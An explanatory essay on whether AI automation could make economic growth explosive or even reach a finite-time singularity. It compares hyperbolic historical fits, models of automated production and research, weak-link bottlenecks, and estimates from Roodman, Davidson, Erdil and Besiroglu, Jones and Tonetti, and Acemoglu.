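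Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that real systems always round off a mathematical singularity, and that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand they had studied. They concluded that the slowdown might be the start of the change of regime that the singularity signals. This is possible, but they could then count both acceleration and deceleration as support for the theory, so the data can hardly test it.

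### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman fitted his model to world output rather than population because he considered output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. All amounts are in 1990 dollars.

Earlier fits had treated departures from the curve as errors around a fixed path. Roodman instead built chance into his equation, in which growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks push output up or down, and each shock affects all later output. He estimated the equation from the data and ran it forward 10,000 times. Some simulated histories took off before 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000. The median year in which output became infinite was 1527.

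Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 give a median year of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a probability of 1 in 10^69 that it never does. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. These figures allow for chance and for imprecise estimates of the equation's parameters, but not for the equation being wrong, which is much more likely than 1 in 10^69.

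If output followed a smooth curve that ends in 2047, growth would have to speed up well before then. Output would reach $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, when output doubled.

Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it to the data up to one date and comparing the next figure with the range of paths it predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. The model therefore predicted too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades. These errors led Roodman to conclude that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past, which partly supports Hanson's view, even though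 the farming and industrial revolutions look like small bumps in one long rise on a graph of the whole period.

### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a reasonable conventional forecast in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. He compared his historical fit with this very different forecast as a check, and did not predict that anything would become infinite in 2047.

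Roodman's argument for taking the curve seriously comes from theory. Robert Solow's textbook model of growth treats improvements in technology and increases in the workforce as set outside the model. If both continue at a fixed rate, the whole economy can grow steadily. When Roodman let output feed back into every input, steady growth disappeared, and the inputs either grew without limit in finite time or decayed towards zero.

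In his simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs, and output quadruples to 4, as it did for the bakeries with a better recipe. In the next generation each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, which triples the inputs and raises output ninefold to 36. By the same rule, the generation after that would multiply output by 49.

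Roodman concludes from this that the economy is unstable over the long run and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, it produced an implosion instead of an explosion. He doubts that the slower growth of recent decades shows the acceleration is over, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but he also says he does not know whether most technological progress lies ahead or behind. If the old pattern continues, he expects another large but finite economic explosion, most likely caused by AI.

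In Kremer's model, growth would accelerate again if societies could once more turn output into researchers, as they did when better harvests led to more people. Alexander (2019) named a blog post *1960* after the year in which, he wrote, the singularity was "cancelled". The post, which he labelled "very speculative", suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. Each increase in output would then pay for more research and raise the growth rate again, whereas growth in Hanson's next era would settle at a new steady rate. The timing would depend on when the substitute for human researchers arrived. The fitted dates of 2026, 2047 and 2052 cannot be used to predict this, since they all assume that the feedback never stopped.

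## The view that automation would make growth explosive

The fall in births broke the feedback from output to invention, but machines that did people's work could restore it. Davidson based his 2021 analysis on this idea.

Automation can raise growth to a higher, steady rate when machines replace workers in production. If those machines also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising. Machines that do research can produce a finite-time singularity, but only if the difficulty of finding new ideas does not rise too quickly.

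### Machines in place of workers

Suppose machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines. Output then depends only on the stock of capital K, and doubling K doubles output. If one unit of capital produces A units of output a year, then Y = AK. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, while a fraction d of the existing capital wears out each year. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate

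growth = sA − d

The size of the economy does not appear in this formula, so growth is exponential. The table assumes that the economy saves 25% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (A) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 10 years |
| 1 | 20% | just under 4 years |
| 2 | 45% | just under 2 years |

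The first row is close to a rich economy today, so replacing workers does not guarantee fast growth. Growth is fast only if machines are also cheap compared with what they produce. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Today A would fall if capital grew much faster than the workforce and technology, but in the automated economy it stays constant however much capital people build.

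Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how cheap the machines would have to be in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Their model has no technical progress. The economy divides its savings between ordinary capital and digital workers, and output grows by more than 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

They assumed that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On that assumption, hardware for one digital worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a saving rate of 20% was enough for explosive growth. Western countries have often saved that much.

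The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a digital worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output to grow by 30% a year. With a saving rate of 20%, the economy would grow by about 6%. Hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, so the higher estimate would delay the result by about eight years rather than rule it out. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out the cost of robot bodies and assumed that machines wear out slowly. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

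Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an objection to counting digital workers as extra people. A world with twice as many people may produce twice as much without making anyone richer. If output figures leave out what the machines use, humans would have to consume far more for measured growth to be explosive, and that may require better goods as well as more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

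Machines can drive fast growth even if people are still needed to make consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods takes both capital and labour. If capital's share in making consumer goods is one-third and the stock of machines grows by 21% a year, consumption grows by 7%.

Firms would also eventually adopt such machines even if their price never fell, because economic growth raises wages. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a robot becomes worth buying once capital per worker exceeds a certain fraction of its price. Erdil and Besiroglu use American figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers. With those figures, a robot that could do everything a worker does and lasted as long as other capital would be worth buying at almost $1 million, so the main obstacle is that no such robot exists.

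### Machines that keep improving

Technical progress adds to growth in two ways. It makes existing machines more productive, and it lets each year's savings produce more new machines. If technology improves at a yearly rate g, the growth rate becomes

growth = g + sA − d

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, once an economy has automated the production of all goods, its growth rate rises because its level of technology, A, keeps rising.

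If A starts at 1 and improves by 2% a year, with saving and wear as in the table, output grows by 22% in the first year. Growth reaches 47% a year after 35 years, when A has doubled, and 97% after 70 years. Growth is super-exponential, but output stays finite at every date. The growth rate takes decades to double because it can rise only about as fast as technology improves. Most of the break from today's growth comes at the start, when machines replace workers.

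Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions, the growth rate keeps rising even if people save less as they get richer, because better machines keep raising the return on saving.

Land and other natural resources limit growth more strongly. If they earn a fixed share of income, the growth rate settles at g, the rate at which technology improves, divided by that share, instead of rising forever. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. With a share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, growth settles at 20%, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital earns only a third of income. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually limit growth much more.

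### Machines that do research

So far technology has improved at a rate set from outside the model. The last step is to let machines improve technology themselves. The earlier equation for ideas was

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Ord applies it to research on AI software, where A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power and L is research labour, human or AI. As before, δ is researchers' productivity, λ allows for duplicated work and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 52%.

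If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour depends on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it. With C for computing power, L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation given at the start, with r equal to 1+λ−β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the next ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1.

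The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every year if the rate stayed constant.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent r | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| First doubling | 11 months | 13 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 16 months |
| Time to complete ten doublings | 4.2 years | 34 years |
| Later course | infinite after 4.8 years | ever slower in percentage terms |

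The first doubling takes almost the same time in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which one applied. Ord adds that this equation describes growing efficiency rather than growing intelligence, and in effect models an explosion of labour. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a real singularity would also require the generation time (the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build) to fall quickly towards zero.

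### Automating research in the whole economy

The same condition applies when machines do research for the whole economy but production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek use an economy-wide estimate that λ is about a third of β. In that case, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would eventually raise the rate of technological improvement from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

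Research could still see a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if the software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers, and the chips' total capacity had been doubling every ten months. The surge might last long enough to produce machines that could also replace workers in production.

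Growth can be explosive, in the sense of super-exponential, if automation advances in production too. With α for the exponent on capital in production, the condition becomes

λ/β + α > 1

Today α is about one-third, so with λ/β at one-third the sum is only two-thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu derived the same condition in different notation. They used 0.32 for λ/β, so α has to exceed 0.68. If α is the share of tasks that machines do, machines would have to take over about half of the work that people do now. If machines can do all the work in production, α is 1 and the condition holds however quickly ideas become harder to find.

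Aghion and colleagues also showed that a finite-time singularity can occur without full automation, but only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly one. In one of their examples, machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if it rises more than in proportion to the square root of technology. When σ is below one, they find that machines must do every task for a singularity to occur, because any remaining human work limits growth.

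Even with automated research, the growth rate might not keep rising. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which extra researchers working at the same time eventually add almost nothing, for instance because each experiment depends on the result of the last. The growth rate then approaches a ceiling. Competition between innovators could also limit it. A firm profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it, so very rapid progress may leave too little time to recover the cost of research. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

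Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would almost certainly raise growth a great deal, but that automating research alone could have anything from a moderate effect to a more explosive one than automating production. The size of that effect depends largely on how well machines can do research in parallel and on whether they need information that only the wider economy can generate.

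### Research sectors that feed one another

Using a single value of λ and a single value of β for all research ignores the fact that chips, software and farm machinery have improved at very different rates. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore modelled a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. They use "explosive" to mean super-exponential growth.

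The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software lets each chip run more AI workers, and better chips provide more computing power for the same money. The extra AI workers then improve software, chips and other technology. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, which pays for more chips and research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

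According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether this happens depends only on labour's share of income, the diminishing returns in each technology sector and the share of tasks in each sector that AI does. For a simple economy with these ingredients, the condition can take the form

f_S·q_S + f_H·q_H + f_T·q_T/w + f_Y > 1

The subscripts stand for software research (S), hardware research (H), research on other technology (T) and the production of goods and services (Y). Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. Each q is the sector's returns to research, λ/β, the percentage by which its technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Labour's share of income is w.

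To see what the condition means, suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1%. If AI does half of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by about 0.5%. With q_S at 1.2, software eventually improves by 0.6%, so the same chips can run 0.6% more AI workers. Better hardware has the same kind of effect. In production, the extra AI workers raise output by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up, and spending on chips rises with output. Improvements in other technology also raise output, and dividing by w accounts for the additional capital that follows. If these effects add up to more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the one before.

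When AI does all the software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to q_S > 1, which is Ord's condition that λ is greater than β.

Trammell and Korinek calculate returns of about 5 for hardware, because semiconductor efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. They put the returns for software above 1. With 5 for hardware, 1.2 for software, one-third for other technology and a labour share of two-thirds, the terms add up to 7.7 if AI does every task. Growth therefore becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of the tasks in every sector.

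Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold of 13%. In their model, automating 8% of tasks already doubles the steady growth rate. The effect is steep because each round of feedback adds to the last. If every round produces half as much as the one before, the total is twice the original effect, and if it produces nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the original.

Hardware accounts for almost two-thirds of the sum. Davidson and colleagues write in the column that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production. But returns of 5 imply a factor of five, which fits their result better, because a factor of ten would lower the threshold to about 8%.

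The next table shows how the threshold changes with different returns to research.

| Returns to research | Share of tasks needed in every sector |
|---|---|
| Hardware 5, software 1.2, other technology one-third | 13% |
| The same, but hardware 2.5 | 19% |
| The same, but hardware 1 | 27% |
| One-third in all three | 46% |

Trammell and Korinek warn that the figure of 5 depends on the assumption that chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries. If it did gain, the true returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

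### A singularity within six years

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. When they set the pace to match recent trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not forecast when that will happen.

The 5% of tasks in other sectors matters more than its size suggests. With the values above, software contributes 1.2 to the sum, and the other sectors add about 0.3, mostly through hardware. Growth would therefore still be explosive if the returns to software research were as low as 0.7. If they were one-third, as for other technology, the sum would be about 0.66 and there would be no singularity.

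The date of the singularity is less certain than the acceleration of growth. In Ord's simpler equation, if AI software starts out tripling in efficiency each year, the singularity arrives after six years when r is 1.15, after 18 years when r is 1.05 and after 91 years when r is 1.01. That starting rate matches an estimate, cited by Davidson and colleagues, that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds a year. Trammell and Korinek cite a slower estimate, in which the computing power needed for many AI abilities halves each year. Using that estimate instead moves the first date from six years to almost ten. Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to become infinite when the loops are only just strong enough.

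The simulation also assumes that tasks have an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so slow progress in human tasks never becomes a bottleneck. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker would add less, and the feedback would weaken as their numbers grew. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure leaves bottlenecks out, so it is best read as an example of how fast the feedback could work under favourable conditions.

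### The path to full automation

Most of these models start with machines that can already do the work and include little about how an economy would get there. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates that transition. It combines models of how computing power produces more capable AI, which tasks AI can automate, and how the economy grows. Investment responds to the expected gains, but adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. Users can change the assumptions online and see how investment, automation and output develop together. GATE is therefore more useful for studying when growth might accelerate than for proving that it must.

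The transition to automation could bring very fast growth even if the economy later returned to its old growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, while people and other scarce inputs move to the remaining 10%. Each remaining task then gets ten times as much input. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold rather than tenfold, because the automated tasks also stop limiting production.

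A hundredfold rise would mean growth above 30% a year only if it took less than about 18 years. Over 50 years, growth would average just under 10% a year. The calculation also assumes that AI can supply unlimited amounts of the automated work. If AI could increase the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider this argument weaker than those based on cheap digital workers and automated research.

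Governments could also slow the transition by restricting the training of AI systems or their use in places such as courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI. They compare such regulation to Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints abroad despite export bans, and skilled workers emigrated illegally. The comparison supports their view that such technology spreads despite restrictions, but controls on large computing centres might be easier to enforce than Britain's bans were.

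In 2021 Davidson tentatively estimated that, if sufficiently advanced AI arrived, there was a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation would arrive and bring such growth by 2100. Their forecast was bolder because it did not assume that the necessary AI would arrive.

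## The view that growth would speed up slowly or stay on trend

Machines have been taking over human work for more than 150 years, but growth in the United States has not sped up. American income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, despite the Great Depression and the rebound that followed. Electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and some of them made research itself more productive. In an essay described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

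Jones, whose 1995 equation for ideas appears in many models of explosive growth, offers two readings of the growth record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). AI may raise growth only slowly, because the tasks that machines do badly will hold back total output. Or the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from falling below 2%, and AI may do the same for a while longer. Both readings are consistent with Jones's expectation that AI will be the most transformative technology of our lifetime.

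### Why infinite software would add so little

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast the other tasks improve. Michael Kremer, who built the population model described earlier, developed the idea in his 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development. The name refers to the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one.

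Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this idea as a formula. They combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, this has the same form as the earlier example of capital and labour, Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). When σ is below one, each task's term shrinks as its output grows. If machines make some tasks infinitely productive, the terms for those tasks fall to zero, but the other terms remain. Suppose the infinitely productive tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. The sum in brackets then falls to 1−s of its old value, and total output is multiplied by

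(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows this factor for three values of s.

| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. If half of labour's two-thirds share of output pays for work that a person could do remotely at a computer, making all such work infinitely productive would raise output by 19% when σ is 0.3, though Jones and Tonetti print 18%. Conversable Economist also reports 19% from Jones's published essay, for replacing all cognitive labour.

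The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work did nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%, even with no additional capital. The same assumption explains why the formula gives only a tenfold rise in output for Erdil and Besiroglu's example of 90% automation, for which they calculated a hundredfold rise. Since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician, the smaller gain is more plausible in the first few years than in the long run.

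The results also depend on σ being well below one. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are below one, and because computers' share of income is smaller than it was in 2000. However, estimates of σ vary widely.

### What automation contributed after 1950

If weak links limit output, past growth should have come largely from automating them. Jones and Tonetti tested this by measuring how much automation contributed to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by additional machines and workers.

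In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while people barely get better at the task. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950. The model therefore divides productivity growth into two parts:

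TFP growth = b + capital share × gap

Here b is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as better use of resources. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. The capital share measures how much the automated tasks count in total output.

To estimate b, Jones and Tonetti started from labour productivity in American private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. It rose by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation contributed to this rise by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this added 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 points, to annual growth. Subtracting that from 2.3 gives a b of −0.1. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 points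 a year faster than people.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes a report on them. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those with high labour costs.

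They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. About 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. Better machines would have made those tasks so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero by 2023, instead of 42%, and further improvements would hardly have affected total output. If machines had instead been limited to the tasks they did in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20% of its productivity growth over the next 30 years, and the motor industry 57%.

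Jones and Tonetti present the 87% as a minimum, but it depends on σ and ChatGPT's estimates. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error.

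They label the paper preliminary, and its results have already changed. At a February 2026 seminar, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they attributed about half of past growth to automation and put the gap at 5 points. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence about the exact size of automation's contribution, but the argument for why machines must spread to new tasks does not depend on that figure.

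### Acceleration that takes decades

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research tasks as well. This adds a feedback loop between automation and new ideas, which they call a flywheel, but weak links slow it down.

They ran the model with two rates of progress. In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The table compares results from the paper's March 2026 version with newer ones from slides Jones presented in May.

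| Result | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Economy behaves like the computer industry: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| The same: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13% |
| The same: income per person in 2050, relative to the old trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The March version projects that, if past patterns continue, income per person will be only 13% above the old trend after several decades. The paper's text dates this to 2060, but its growth rates imply about 2075.

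In a simulation where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always require people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, which the American economy has not sustained since then, so the date is best read as about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave this way.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in a single number, Φ. If output rises by 1%, research spending rises too, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output by a further Φ%. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. In the computer-industry simulation, Φ is 2.06. With an exponent r of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, the simple growth equation would reach a singularity in 23 years. The simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

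If past patterns continue, Φ is 0.95. Growth then approaches a steady rate of

Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1% a year, that rate is 19%, although the economy would take a very long time to approach it. The result is very sensitive because Φ is so close to 1. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. Slow acceleration this century is therefore compatible with extreme growth much later.

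### The last tasks that people do

The long-run outcome depends on what happens to the last tasks that people do. Machines may never take over some of them. As examples, Jones and Tonetti suggest helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. In their simulations, such tasks make up 3% of the total. Alternatively, machines may do every task after a certain date, or people's share of tasks may shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

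| Human tasks in the long run | Capital share | If past patterns continue | If the economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% remain for ever | falls to zero | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | growth eventually falls to 0.5% |
| The share shrinks towards zero | stays near 37% | growth climbs towards 19% | income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| None after a certain date | rises to 100% | growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | income becomes infinite around 2060 |

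The 0.5% in the table is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, everything else eventually becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to the people doing those tasks. Output can then grow only as fast as they improve.

If past patterns continue, the three paths will be indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show whether growth would eventually explode or fade.

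### If automation itself speeds up

Both simulations base their pace of progress on history, but AI could change that pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation, because its author expects automation to happen earlier.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that shows how much the pace matters. The model keeps weak links, with σ at 0.5, but lets users choose how many tasks AI affects and how widely firms use it. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper, which describes three scenarios up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

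Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme scenario. By then, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work in the extreme scenario, and output grows by 15% a year, about twice the 2030 rate in Jones's computer-industry simulation. Weak links therefore produce a slow acceleration only if machines also take over tasks fairly slowly.

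Almost all of this growth comes from cheaper production. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario, because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they put the median answers into the model, output in 2030 was about 8% higher than without AI, close to the result in the substantial scenario.

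Economists who expect slow growth do not necessarily expect slow progress in AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links.

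### Why growth might stay near 2%

Growth may not accelerate if AI only offsets forces that would otherwise slow it. Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. As ideas become harder to find, an economy needs ever more research, or ever better research tools, just to keep growing at 2%. Electricity and computers may have been such tools, and AI may be the next. Economists cannot tell from the steady trend alone whether the theory is right, because they cannot observe how fast the economy would have grown without those inventions.

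The best-known estimate of a small effect is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by roughly 0.7% in total over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist people in nearly 20% of tasks. Firms could do so profitably in only about a quarter of those cases. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade. He excluded most work that involves the physical world, such as construction, and work with a central social element, such as psychiatry. He thought doctors could benefit, but only from much more reliable AI.

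Acemoglu calculates the gain by multiplying the affected tasks' share of the economy by the average cost saving. Klement, in *AI gets the ice bucket challenge*, gives Acemoglu's exact result as 0.66%, which implies an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. The most optimistic savings raise the result to only 0.89%. For changes this small, the value of σ hardly matters. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he includes few tasks and modest savings, whereas Jones and Tonetti get small effects even from unlimited improvement.

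Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year. They questioned some of the data behind Acemoglu's estimate and calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. Over a decade, this comes to about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's method would give 7% only if AI cut costs by 35% in all of the 20% of tasks that he started from. An extra 0.7 points a year would raise growth from about 2% to somewhat below 3%, which is far from an explosion.

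The two sides have not moved much closer. In June 2026 Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu close to their modest scenario and Aghion and Bunel in their substantial one. Acemoglu's method fixes the list of affected tasks in advance, which is its weakness. If AI became good at many more tasks, the estimate would be too low even if every other step were right.

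Slow adoption could keep growth near its trend even if AI can do far more. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that the effects of earlier technologies appeared in the data only years or decades later, once businesses had changed how they worked.

AI adoption has been broad but shallow so far. Nick Bloom and colleagues surveyed 6,000 executives, and Markus’ Academy (2026) summarised the results. About 70% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three, a much larger effect than Acemoglu predicts.

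Recent productivity figures can be interpreted in two ways. In Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford described American productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes much of the recent increase to firms using their equipment more intensively. Without that effect, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

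Falling population growth also works against acceleration, because it slows growth in the number of researchers. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, returns to research are one-third, so research effort must grow by 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. World population has never grown that fast. Countries can move a larger share of their people into research, but only up to a point. After that, AI would have to make up the missing research effort before it could raise growth above its old trend.

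Jones and Tonetti assume that population keeps growing by 1% a year, faster than world population grows today. Under this assumption, growth approaches a steady rate of 19% if past patterns continue. That rate would be 9.5% if population grew by 0.5% a year, and growth would eventually fall to zero if population stayed constant. But in the computer-industry simulation, the feedback is strong enough for growth to explode even if the population stops growing.

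## Does the long record show accelerating growth?

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman based their forecasts on the past, so their forecasts depend on the quality of the historical figures. Many economic historians favour a third reading, in which growth stayed slow for thousands of years and then took off once, in Britain and its neighbours. DeLong (2017) takes the title *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* from a statistician, Shalizi, who placed the great break in the Industrial Revolution. On this reading, nothing in the earlier record points to another break.

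| | Separate eras | One hyperbola | Single take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of farming | growth jumps | growth keeps rising gradually | no lasting jump needed |
| 5000 BC to 1500 | steady rate | rate rises with output | slow, with no clear trend |
| Industrial Revolution | second jump | the same curve, plus chance | a break with its own causes |
| Since 1960 | steady rate | rate keeps rising | steady or falling rate |
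| Future | another jump is likely | output heads for infinity | no prediction |

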